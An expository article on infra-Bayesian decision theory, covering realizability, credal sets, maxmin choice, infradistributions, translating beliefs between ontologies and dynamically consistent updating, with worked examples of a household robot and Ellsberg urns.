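# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and the translation of beliefs between ontologies

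## Background: hypotheses, probabilities and ontologies

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs, learn and choose when the world is too complicated for any of its models to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), have developed it since 2020. A belief in ordinary Bayesian theory is a single probability distribution, while a belief in infra-Bayesianism is a set of distributions or a more general object that Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution. According to the entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics wiki, infradistributions generalise the sets of distributions used in the field of imprecise probability, and those sets generalise single distributions.

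A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, treats the agent as part of the physical world and lets rival theories describe that world in different terms. The original work and the extension both start from faults in the standard Bayesian picture of a rational agent.

### The Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each one a candidate description of how the world works. A hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, usually depending on what the agent does. The agent also has a prior, which is a weight for each hypothesis. It fixes these weights before any evidence comes in, and they add up to 1. After an observation the agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $o$,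 the new weight is

$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(h)\,P(o \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(o \mid h')}.$$

To choose an action, the agent needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Many infra-Bayesian texts instead use a loss function, which the agent tries to minimise and which differs only in sign. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy traces the mathematical side of this to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that under some reasonable assumptions maximising expected utility is always the correct way to decide.

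A household robot looks after a room with a table, a chair and a lamp. Its utility is 1 if the chair is at the table in the morning and 0 if not. It has two hypotheses, each with a weight of one half. Under the first, somebody moves the chair on 80 percent of nights, and under the second, on 20 percent. The robot can lock the door, which guarantees that the chair stays in place but lowers its utility by 0.6. If it leaves the door unlocked, the chair stays put with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. Locking the door gives a utility of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the robot leaves it unlocked. In the morning the chair is by the window. The weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.8, and the probability that the chair stays put the next night falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is less than 0.4, so the robot now does better to lock the door.

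The robot learned only by changing the weights on its two hypotheses. The hypotheses themselves did not change, so if neither is true, reweighting them cannot produce a true one.

### Realizability

Adding hypotheses helps, but the robot cannot add them all. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb points to the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which rule out a prior that treats all environments as equally likely, or even as possible. The agent therefore has to leave some environments out, and realizability is the assumption that the true one is not among them. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment any probability above zero. Otherwise it is misspecified.

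With a grain of truth the agent is in good shape. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the merging of opinions guarantees that its predictions will come to match what actually happens, so long as it keeps to the same policy (the rule by which it picks its actions). It may stay wrong for ever about what would have happened under a different policy. With a misspecified prior the theorem no longer applies, and the results vary a good deal, as Gelb shows with a coin. An agent watches an endless series of flips, assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, and treats every bias as equally likely. After $n$ flips with $s$ heads, it gives the next head a probability of

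$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really has a fixed bias, this number converges to it. If the flips simply alternate, heads then tails, the number converges to ½, which misses the pattern completely but is the best that this set of hypotheses has to offer. Now let the coin give one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run the agent gives a probability of about ⅔ to the side that will not come up once in the next run. It needs roughly a third of that run to get its forecast back to even, and because the runs keep doubling, so do the stretches of bad forecasts. This agent never settles on even a decent approximation.

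Choosing a richer set of hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the agent has to compute with every hypothesis in the set. Each hypothesis must therefore take less computation to run than the agent itself, and in Kosoy's words on AXRP the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A world that contains the agent is bigger still. Self-prediction runs into the same limit, since an agent that received a forecast of its own next action could do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity and applies it to agents that model one another. If one agent, Omega, can model another, Bob, without any error, then Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model of Omega would have to contain a flawless model of Bob himself.

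A reader of Gelb's post offered a counterexample to this limit. Suppose that an unknown function takes a graph (points, some of them joined by lines) and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can find out which function it faces by submitting a single graph of $n$ points with every pair joined and seeing whether the answer is $n$ or 1. So a learner can sometimes tell apart hypotheses that it could never run. A respondent accepted the example but called it contrived, arguing that rescuing realizability would require a set of hypotheses that people can actually write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the real universe. This argument makes the failure of realizability overwhelmingly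 plausible but does not prove it.

Other repairs exist, and they do not reach far enough. Kosoy mentions guarantees for misspecified priors that hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles down in the long run to a stable pattern of frequencies. She objects that the interesting things in the real world happen before anything settles. Learning theorists also have good results without realizability for pure prediction problems. For reinforcement learning, where the agent's own actions change what it sees next, Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, report that there are few such results. (Diffractor is Appel's pen name.)

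*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* observes that Bayesianism is on the rise in the behavioural sciences, even though philosophers worry that no human or animal could update infinitely many beliefs exactly with each new piece of evidence. Kosoy's complaint is about guarantees. She says Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Every hypothesis they have implies this false claim, so they give it probability one, and no evidence can lower that probability.

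### Knightian uncertainty and credal sets

An agent without that dogma needs some way to leave a question open. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where nobody has a basis for assigning them. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability is now called Knightian uncertainty. A standard example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all yellow or all black. The probability of drawing red is ⅓. The probability of drawing yellow is either ⅔ or 0, and the agent has no idea which. A Bayesian who gives the two cases equal weight also assigns yellow a probability of ⅓, and then treats bets on yellow and red as equivalent, even though the probability for red comes from a count of the balls and the one for yellow comes from ignorance.

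A credal set distinguishes the two. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. For the urn, the set consists of all distributions that give red probability ⅓, yellow some probability $t$ between 0 and ⅔, and black the rest. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45. An infra-Bayesian agent scores each act by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

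This loosens the realizability requirement. The robot can now represent the hypothesis "the lamp is on every evening" as the set of all distributions under which that holds, with no restriction on the chair. The hypothesis remains true even if the chair moves in ways too complex for the robot to compute. The robot still has a prior, but over sets of this kind. The real world must still fall inside one of these sets, but that is a much easier condition to meet than having one distribution that is right about everything.

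### How the framework developed

Kosoy had already published scattered posts on what she called incomplete models. Appel set out to turn them into one short post, found that the mathematics did not quite work, and after five months the two had a new theory. By their account, almost all of the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel wrote the text and worked out the proofs from sketches. The first sequence of posts came out in August 2020. Kosoy acknowledges that economists had long used sets of probabilities, though she had read little of that work when the idea came to her. She and Appel added the link to reinforcement learning and a generalisation that lets the agent update its beliefs without coming into conflict with its earlier plans.

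In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel presented physicalism in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* as a theory of "naturalized induction", meaning how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of. Kosoy explained the theory in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) and has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism. The new name fits the metaphysics better. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a follow-up, describes the underlying metaphysics as the view that a thing exists if a particular computation runs, in any way, somewhere in the universe.

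Kosoy also continued to develop the learning theory. In May 2024 she published work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and in April 2025 she announced another paper on the theory of learning. She and Appel now make up a research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request to hire a third member, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as "robust learning".

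Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a better starting point for newcomers than the 2020 sequence, which opens with a note that its notation is obsolete and a referral to Gelb's series. The series has five parts, with the second and third dating from May and August 2025, and uses credal sets for as long as possible before introducing more general objects. The change of notation still causes confusion because older and newer texts often use different words for the same thing.

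### One room, two descriptions

The first sequence dealt with realizability. Physicalism addresses a second assumption, which is easy to miss because it is implicit in the notation. Here, an ontology is the set of states that a hypothesis uses to describe the world. The robot's room can be described in at least two ontologies. In the furniture ontology, a state lists where the table, the chair and the lamp stand and whether the lamp is on. In the atomic ontology, a state lists the kind, position and velocity of every atom between the walls, with no entry for "chair".

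In the Bayesian picture, all hypotheses are assumed to share one set of states. Both of the robot's hypotheses about the night were about furniture, so it could multiply the probability each one gave to "chair at the table" by that hypothesis's weight and add the results. Its utility function was also defined on furniture. Suppose the robot then learns some physics and adds a third hypothesis, stated in atoms, which predicts things the others cannot, such as a chair leg charring next to a heater. The sum is no longer meaningful, because two of its terms are probabilities of furniture arrangements and the third is a probability of atomic ones. The utility function isn't defined on atoms either. Researchers say that an agent is in an ontological crisis when its values are stated in an ontology that its best theory no longer uses. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a machine whose only goal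 is paperclips but which would do well to model the universe as quantum fields.

Reinforcement learning has a standard answer to the first half of the problem, which is to let the shared states be histories, or records of what the agent did and observed. A hypothesis about furniture and a hypothesis about atoms can both predict the pixels of the robot's camera, and the robot can weigh them by how well they predict. But the atomic hypothesis then needs an extra piece to specify which atoms make up the camera and how their motions become pixels. Kosoy and Appel call this piece a bridge rule and argue that it makes the hypothesis considerably longer. Histories are poorly suited to the second half of the problem, because a robot that cares only about pixels would value a photograph of the chair taped over its lens as much as the chair itself. Kosoy says more generally on AXRP that human values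 are not necessarily expressible in terms of a person's inputs and outputs.

Instead, a dictionary could translate atomic states into furniture states, so that the old utility function applies again. Many atomic states would map to the same chair position, which does no harm. Translation is harder for a chair with one leg sawn off, or for a heap of sawdust and screws, because the furniture ontology doesn't specify what to call them. The dictionary is also another bridge rule, and each new physical theory would need its own. Perhaps no dictionary is necessary. One reader of the physicalism work supposed that a large enough space of possibilities could hold both the furniture states and the atomic states.

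When two hypotheses describe the world in terms that do not match, the agent needs terms in which to compare them and terms in which to state what it wants. Each of these proposals is an attempt to specify those terms.

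## Beliefs as sets of measures, and choice by the worst case

All of these proposals build on how an infra-Bayesian agent holds a belief within a single ontology, which an ontology with just two states, red and black, can illustrate. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), starts from the Ellsberg paradox. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II also holds 100 red and black balls, but the subject doesn't know how many are red. The subject must price four bets on a ball drawn from each urn, one for each color and urn, and each bet pays 100 dollars if it wins. People usually value the two bets on urn I equally and the two bets on urn II equally, but they value the bets on urn II less.

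No prior can produce this pattern. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of $q$ values a bet on red at $100q$ dollars and a bet on black at $100(1-q)$ dollars, assuming reward is proportional to money. The two values add up to 100 dollars for either urn. If both bets on urn II were worth less than both bets on urn I, the values for urn II would add up to less than 100 dollars.

A Bayesian can answer that people are making a mistake. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement, even after looking clearly at the evidence.

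An agent with a credal set can decline in this way and still price the bets. For urn II, its belief is an interval from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$ for the probability of red. The lowest expected payoff is $100q_{\min}$ for a bet on red and $100(1-q_{\max})$ for a bet on black.

| Belief about red in urn II | Bet on red | Bet on black | Both bets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
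| Credal set [0.4, 0.6] | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Credal set [0, 1] | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The interval [0, 1] stands for complete ignorance, and an agent who holds it won't pay anything for either bet. If somebody checks the urn and reports at least 40 balls of each colour, the interval shrinks to [0.4, 0.6] and each bet is worth 40 dollars. Bets on urn I are still worth 50 dollars, so the agent prefers them, as people do. As the last column shows, these values do not add up the way ordinary expected values do. Whoever owns both bets gets 100 dollars for certain, so the pair is worth more than the two bets' separate values added together.

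### The maxmin rule

The general rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected reward is highest. If $\kappa$ is the credal set and $r(a,s)$ is the reward of act $a$ in state $s$, the agent picks

$$a^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \min_{\nu \in \kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \nu}[r(a,s)].$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989 and called it maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the standard treatment of the sets themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the long history of such models.

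The agent takes the minimum over expected rewards, so the rule is much less pessimistic than planning for the worst outcome. The worst outcome of a bet on urn I is winning nothing, but the agent values the bet at 50 dollars because it knows the urn's probabilities and uses them to average the possible winnings, as a Bayesian would.

On AXRP, Kosoy describes the rule as if an adversary picked a distribution from the set. She and Appel call this adversary Murphy. The mathematics is that of a two-player zero-sum game, but there is no second player. In her thesis, Kosoy treats the "opponent" as a way to express risk-aversion towards the uncertainty that has no probabilities.

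Kosoy defends the minimum on the grounds that if the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn those hypotheses, then in the long run it gets at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning has no comparable guarantee. She was replying to an early reader of the 2020 posts, who suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory were adjusted. A better-known rival is minimax regret, where the agent minimises the gap between what it gets and what it could have got. Kosoy says this rule reduces to maxmin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. She also mentions a theorem that almost any guarantee one might want has an infra-Bayesian form, but it was unpublished when she cited it.

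A credal set has to be closed and convex, but this requirement doesn't affect which act the agent chooses. Suppose the agent hears that urn II contains either exactly 40 or exactly 60 red balls. The probability $q$ of drawing red is then either 0.4 or 0.6, and making this set convex means adding every value in between. The expected reward of any act changes linearly with $q$, so its lowest value is always at 0.4 or 0.6, and the added values don't change the worst case.

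Mixing acts, by contrast, can help. If the agent with the set [0, 1] is offered one of the two bets on urn II for free, it values each at 0. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which to take, it wins with probability ½ whatever is in the urn, so the toss is worth 50 dollars. A Bayesian never gains by tossing a coin. The 50-dollar value assumes that the contents of the urn cannot depend on the toss. Kosoy and Appel did not want to assume that everywhere, since a random number generator can be biased or insecure. Their agents therefore follow deterministic policies, and any coin is part of the environment.

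### From credal sets to infradistributions

A single distribution is a credal set with one member. Kosoy and Appel call a belief "crisp" if a credal set fully describes it. Crisp beliefs are enough for the urns, but not once the agent updates, because it then has to remember how much probability each distribution gave the observation and how much reward was expected from the cases that did not happen.

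An a-measure has room for both. It is a pair $(m, b)$. The first part, $m$, is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total mass can differ from 1. It equals some probability distribution $\mu$ times a scale factor $\lambda \ge 0$. The second part, $b \ge 0$, is an amount of reward already secured elsewhere. For an act that brings a reward $f(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state $s$, the a-measure gives the value

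$$m(f) + b = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b.$$

With finitely many states these are simple objects. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, points out that a measure on $n$ states is just a list of $n$ numbers, so an a-measure is a point with $n+1$ coordinates, none of them negative. An infradistribution is a suitable set $B$ of such points, and the agent scores an act by the lowest value over the set:

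$$h(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in B} \big( m(f) + b \big).$$

A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0. To be "suitable", $B$ must be non-empty, closed and convex. It must also satisfy $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$, so that an act that always yields a reward of 0 is worth 0 and an act that always yields a reward of 1 is worth 1. A technical condition keeps the value from jumping when the rewards change slightly.

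The remaining condition deals with duplicates. Two different sets can give each act the same value, as {0.4, 0.6} and [0.4, 0.6] do. Kosoy and Appel therefore add to each set every point that never lowers a minimum, and they prove that two sets filled up this way are equal exactly when they give each act the same value. For example, the point (0.5, 0.5; 0) has mass 0.5 on red, mass 0.5 on black and $b = 0$. The point (0.2, 0.5; 0.3) replaces 0.3 of the mass on red with a guaranteed reward of 0.3. No act earns more than 1 on red, so no act does worse at the new point, and adding it never lowers a minimum. The difference between the two points is (−0.3, 0; 0.3), which has negative mass. To represent such differences, Kosoy and Appel allow measures with negative parts, so long as $b$ is at least as large as the total negative mass, and they call the resulting pairs sa-measures. Some ordinary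 a-measure always attains the minimum, so allowing negative mass doesn't change the value of any act.

The extra generality can make it best to stake only part of one's money. Suppose an agent owns 0.5 and can stake any amount $x$ of it on red at even odds. Its belief consists of the a-measures (0.75, 0.25; 0) and (0, 0.5; 0.5), plus any others the conditions require. Under the first, the bet is worth $0.5 + 0.5x$, which favours a large stake. Under the second, it is worth $0.5(0.5 - x) + 0.5 = 0.75 - 0.5x$, which favours a small one. The lower of the two values is highest at $x = 0.25$, where both equal 0.625, so the agent stakes half its money. With a crisp belief and a single bet of this kind, the value rises or falls in proportion to the stake, so the best choice, as Kosoy has noted, is always to bet everything or nothing.

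A crisp belief is the claim that the true distribution lies in the set. If it does, the agent can count on a certain minimum reward; otherwise no minimum is guaranteed. The meaning of a general infradistribution is less obvious. The reward the agent can count on varies with the true distribution. Kosoy compares this to a fuzzy set, in which membership is a matter of degree, and says the comparison is exact for some classes of infradistribution.

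### Sets and functionals

The function $h$ takes the rewards of an act and returns a single number. Mathematicians call this kind of function a functional. Kosoy and Appel prove that the $h$ of any infradistribution is monotone, which means that raising a reward in some state never lowers the value of the act. They also prove that it is concave:

$$h\big(pf + (1-p)g\big) \;\ge\; p\,h(f) + (1-p)\,h(g) \quad \text{for } 0 \le p \le 1.$$

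A hedge is worth at least the average value of the bets it combines. With the credal set [0.4, 0.6], half a bet on red plus half a bet on black is worth 50 dollars, while each whole bet is worth 40.

Conversely, every functional $h$ that is monotone and concave, satisfies the continuity condition, and maps the constant act 0 to 0 and the constant act 1 to 1 comes from exactly one infradistribution. Its set consists of all pairs $(m,b)$ for which $m(f) + b \ge h(f)$ for every act $f$. This correspondence is an instance of Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis.

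Viewed as functionals, probability distributions and infradistributions are almost the same. A probability distribution's functional is linear (the inequality above becomes an equality), while an infradistribution's need only be concave. This similarity is why so many notions from probability theory have infra-Bayesian counterparts. Kosoy and Appel usually define an operation on functionals first, because the right definition tends to be obvious there, and then look for the operation on sets that produces the same values.

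But concave functionals are also a fairly general way to describe risk-aversion, so the same $h$ could describe either a risk-averse agent or an ignorant one. The reader who asked about best-case reasoning was uneasy about this, and thought that the facts of the situation should determine the set of measures. The reader gave the example of a sequence of bits in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits come from another agent, who seems to favor 1 slightly. A merely cautious bettor would bet a little on 1 for an odd bit, while an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them. Appel answered that a sensible agent has several hypotheses, some of which make predictions about the odd bits. This seems right as advice, but it leaves open which sets the agent should start with.

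### Losses instead of rewards

The texts on physicalism use loss functions. If the loss of an act is $L = 1 - f$, the lowest expected reward corresponds to the highest expected loss, and the agent picks the act whose highest expected loss is smallest. With 100 dollars as the unit, a bet on red from urn II under [0.4, 0.6] has an expected loss of at most 0.6, which is 1 minus its lowest expected reward of 0.4.

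The switch has a useful side effect. Take an a-measure whose mass $\lambda$ and constant $b$ add up to 1. Then

$$1 - \big(m(f) + b\big) = \lambda - m(f) = m(1 - f) = m(L),$$

and the constant has disappeared. What remains is a contribution, meaning a non-negative measure with a total mass of at most 1. The missing mass stands for cases in which the loss is zero. An ultracontribution is a closed, convex and downward closed set of contributions, and the agent scores an act by its highest expected loss over the set. "Downward closed" means that along with each contribution the set contains every smaller one. This does no harm, because a smaller measure can only give a smaller loss.

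The betting agent's two a-measures both qualify, and become the contributions (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). With a stake of 0.25, the loss is 0.25 on red and 0.75 on black. Both contributions give an expected loss of 0.375, which is 1 minus the 0.625 found before. A-measures whose mass and constant add up to more than 1 have no corresponding contribution, so ultracontributions are less general than infradistributions, though still more general than credal sets. The last part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the same objects as supracontributions.

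### Carrying a belief along a map

Suppose the robot from the earlier example distinguishes three places for the chair: left of the table, right of the table, and by the window. It believes the chair is by the window with probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and has no idea how the rest divides between left and right. A map $g$ sends both "left" and "right" to "at the table", and "window" to "away". The pushforward of the belief along $g$ is the robot's belief about these coarser states. To find it, the robot takes each distribution in the set and adds up the probabilities of the states that $g$ sends to the same coarser state. Here the chair is at the table with probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

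For a-measures, the robot does the same with $m$ and leaves $b$ alone, so that (0.2, 0.1, 0.3; 0.4) becomes (0.3, 0.3; 0.4). The definition is shorter on the side of functionals:

$$(g_* h)(f) = h(f \circ g).$$

To value an act stated in coarse terms, the robot works out the act's utility in each fine state and then applies its old belief. An act with utility 1 if the chair is at the table has value 0.5 under either the coarse or the fine belief. An act that has utility only if the chair is on the left can't be stated in coarse terms. Its value under the fine belief is 0, since all of the remaining probability may be on the right.

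A map from fine states to coarse ones therefore carries beliefs forward and reward functions back. The dictionary from atoms to furniture would be such a map, except that it had no obvious entry for the heap of sawdust. Credal sets can handle this case because they let the map send a state to a whole set of distributions. Kosoy and Appel call such a map an infrakernel. Suppose the chair is intact at the table with probability 0.5, intact by the window with probability 0.3, and sawdust with probability 0.2, and the map sends sawdust to the set of all distributions over "at the table" and "away". The pushforward then gives "at the table" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so the gap in the dictionary becomes Knightian uncertainty in the belief. Somewhat oddly, a robot that chooses by the worst case will count sawdust as "away" if it wants the chair at the table, and as a chair still at the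 table if it wants the chair gone.

### A prior over beliefs

An infra-Bayesian agent has several hypotheses, each with its own infradistribution, and a prior that gives hypothesis $i$ the weight $\zeta_i$. The value of an act is the weighted average of its worst-case values:

$$h(f) = \sum_i \zeta_i\, h_i(f).$$

The robot had two hypotheses about the coming night, under which the chair stays put with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and it could lock the door for a guaranteed utility of 0.4. If the robot treats them as separate hypotheses and gives each a weight of one half, leaving the door unlocked is worth 0.5, as it would be for a Bayesian, so the robot leaves it unlocked. If the robot instead puts both distributions into one credal set, without assigning them probabilities, leaving the door unlocked is worth only 0.2, the worst case, so the robot locks it.

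Most interesting agents combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robot gives weight 0.7 to the hypothesis that the chair stays put with probability 0.8, and weight 0.3 to a hypothesis under which anything may happen to it. The unlocked door is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56. Murphy may choose any member of each hypothesis's set but must average his choices with the robot's weights, so the probability that the chair stays put ranges from 0.56 to 0.86. This interval is itself a credal set, and a mixture of infradistributions is in general another infradistribution, so the whole prior can also be treated as a single belief. Mixing also commutes with the pushforward, meaning that the agent gets the same result whether it mixes before or after applying a map. This takes work to check with sets but is nearly immediate with functionals, because both orders give $\sum_i \zeta_i\,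 h_i(f \circ g)$.

A reader asked Kosoy, in effect, where the weights would come from if the agent cannot write down the true environment. She suggested starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses, even though no feasible agent could compute with it, and then replacing each hypothesis with a looser set that contains it and is easy enough to handle. Each set takes the weight of the hypothesis it replaces. An agent unwilling to commit to these weights can have Knightian uncertainty about them too.

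### Does the worst case paralyse the agent?

People who meet the maxmin rule often object that some disaster is always possible. One reader of the 2020 posts said that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that he did not choose policies by how they do in that case. Another imagined an agent that understood all of physics except for one particle. The agent would treat the particle as an enemy, and might blow up the laboratory if somebody processed data about the particle on a badly secured computer. A third worried that a maxmin agent would burn energy just so that Murphy couldn't use it.

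Kosoy and Appel reply that the minimum is taken only over what a hypothesis leaves open. If a hypothesis caps the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds at one in a million, for example, strokes barely affect the worst expected reward under it. The agent also weights its hypotheses by the prior instead of acting only on the most pessimistic one. Kosoy summarizes the theory as assuming the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown.

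Because the hypotheses are weighted, one whose worst case is the same for every act does not affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike and leave it with nothing, whatever it does. Every act has a worst-case value of 0 under that hypothesis, so each act's total value is 0.95 times its value under the others. The agent therefore ranks the acts as it would if the meteor did not exist. A hypothesis under which everything turns out very well whatever the agent does also leaves the ranking unchanged.

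As one reader objected, real disasters seldom make all acts equally good, since people could still say tearful goodbyes with a meteor on the way. Suppose a day of work is worth 1 if no meteor comes and 0 if one does, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.2 either way. An agent with only Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend every day saying goodbye, because the worst case is 0.2 for goodbyes and 0 for work. Appel granted this. But an agent that gives 0.95 to an ordinary day and 0.05 to the hypothesis that a meteor may or may not come values work at 0.95 and goodbyes at 0.2, so it goes to work. It might still ring its parents if that barely interfered with work. Similarly, burning energy is worthwhile only if the agent gives enough weight to the idea that more available energy means worse disasters.

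This keeps far-fetched disasters from paralysing the agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with weight $w$ can shift the comparison between two acts by at most $w$, as it can for a Bayesian. The two kinds of agent also share a weakness. If the prior consists mainly of hypotheses of the form "do exactly this or lose everything", the agent will follow whichever has the most weight. Appel acknowledges this and notes that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, behaves no better.

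The reply is weaker when the uncertainty is about everyday matters. Suppose that every hypothesis the robot has about the chair allows any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 that it stays put. The robot locks the door and gets 0.4. If the chair actually stays put on 80 percent of nights, leaving the door unlocked would yield 0.8 on average, so the robot gives up half of what it could have had each night. Reweighting these hypotheses doesn't help, because the unlocked door has a worst-case value of 0.2 under all of them. The robot needs a hypothesis with a narrower set, and enough evidence to give that hypothesis most of the weight. Whether agents can find and use such hypotheses in reasonable time is a question for learning theory. The guarantee also does not hold if the truth lies outside all of the agent's sets. Even if the truth lies inside one of them, caution can lower the agent's reward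 when its sets are wide and the true probabilities are more favorable than the worst case.

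## Updating, and worlds that respond to the agent's policy

An agent that acts over time learns between decisions, and the worst-case rule makes learning harder than it is for a Bayesian. The urn with 30 red balls shows why, if the 60 others can now be black and yellow in any proportion. Let $y$ be the probability of drawing yellow, which is between 0 and ⅔. The probability of drawing black is then ⅔ − $y$.

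The agent chooses between act $f$, which pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, and act $g$, which pays 1 if it is black or yellow. The expected reward of $f$ is ⅓ + $y$, which could be as low as ⅓. The expected reward of $g$ is ⅔ whatever $y$ is. The agent therefore plans to choose $g$.

Somebody then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow, and the agent may still change its choice. The obvious update applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set. This removes yellow from each distribution and divides the other two probabilities by 1 − $y$. The probability of red then ranges from ⅓ to 1, and that of black from 0 to ⅔. The worst case is now ⅓ for $f$ and 0 for $g$, so the agent switches to $f$.

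The agent could have predicted this reversal. The two acts pay the same if the ball is yellow, so its choice matters only if the ball is not yellow, and in that case it was certain to prefer $f$ after updating. Yet it preferred $g$ before the draw. A dealer could charge it a fee to swap $f$ for $g$ before the draw and, if the ball isn't yellow, a second fee to swap back.

An agent that avoids such reversals is dynamically consistent. Diffractor and Vanessa state the requirement in terms of policies. If two policies differ only in what they do after some history of actions and observations, and one looks better once that history has happened, it must also have looked better from the start.

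Conditioning each distribution separately fails because, as adamShimi explains, it discards two pieces of information. The first is how well each distribution predicted the observation. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn has no yellow balls and had a probability of only ⅓ if it has no black ones, but the two distributions count equally after conditioning. The second is the reward the agent would have received in the cases now excluded. Act $g$ looks worst after the draw if the urn has no black balls, but yellow was most likely in that case, and $g$ would have paid on yellow.

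### The update rule

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both pieces of information. Kosoy and Appel introduced a-measures for this purpose. An a-measure pairs an unnormalised measure $m$ with an amount $b$ of reward already secured elsewhere. To update, the agent restricts each measure to the states that are still possible, without renormalising it, and adds to $b$ the reward it expected from the excluded states.

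In the urn, each restricted measure has mass ⅓ on red and ⅔ − $y$ on black. Both acts pay 1 on yellow, so $b = y$. The two acts now have the values

$$f:\ \tfrac13 + y, \qquad\qquad g:\ \left(\tfrac23 - y\right) + y = \tfrac23.$$

The lowest value is ⅓ for $f$ and ⅔ for $g$, as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. Leaving the measures unnormalised would not be enough without $b$. The value of $g$ would then be ⅔ − $y$, which can fall to 0, and the agent would still switch.

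To state the rule in general, let $L$ be the set of states that the observation leaves open, and let $u$ be the reward the agent would have received in each of the other states. Write $f_L u$ for the act that brings $f$ in the states in $L$ and $u$ everywhere else. If $h$ is the functional of the old belief, the functional of the new one is

$$h(f \mid L, u) = \frac{h(f_L u) - h(0_L u)}{h(1_L u) - h(0_L u)}.$$

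The subtraction and division restore the conditions $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$. The denominator must be positive. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a post from the 2020 sequence, describes it as very roughly the probability of the observation. In the urn, $h(0_L u)$ is the lowest possible value of $y$, which is 0, and $h(1_L u)$ is 1, so the formula does not change the values ⅓ and ⅔.

Dynamic consistency follows because the agent subtracts the same number from the value of every act and divides by the same positive number, so the acts keep the order they had in the original plan. Bayes' rule is a special case. For a single probability distribution, the reward from the excluded states enters every term as the same constant and cancels, leaving the expected reward of $f$ given $L$.

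### What the rule costs

With more than one distribution, the constant does not cancel. The updated belief depends on $u$ and therefore, unlike a Bayesian's, on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. To see how large the effect is in the urn example, suppose three agents learn that the same ball isn't yellow, but yellow would have paid each of them a different amount. An act pays $r$ on red and $k$ on black.

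| Reward on yellow | Updated value of the act | Belief with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓$r$ + ⅔$k$ | red has probability ⅓ |
| 0 | $r$ | red is certain |
| ½ | ½$r$ + min($k$, ½) | no credal set |

If yellow pays 1, the worst urn has no yellow balls, so the agent acts as if all 60 unknown balls were black. If yellow pays nothing, the worst urn has 60 yellow balls, so any ball that isn't yellow must be red. In the third case, the worst urn depends on whether $k$ is above or below ½. The updated belief consists of the a-measures (½, 1; 0) and (½, 0; ½), with red listed before black, together with the points that never lower a minimum. This illustrates Kosoy's remark that updating a credal set generally produces something that is not a credal set.

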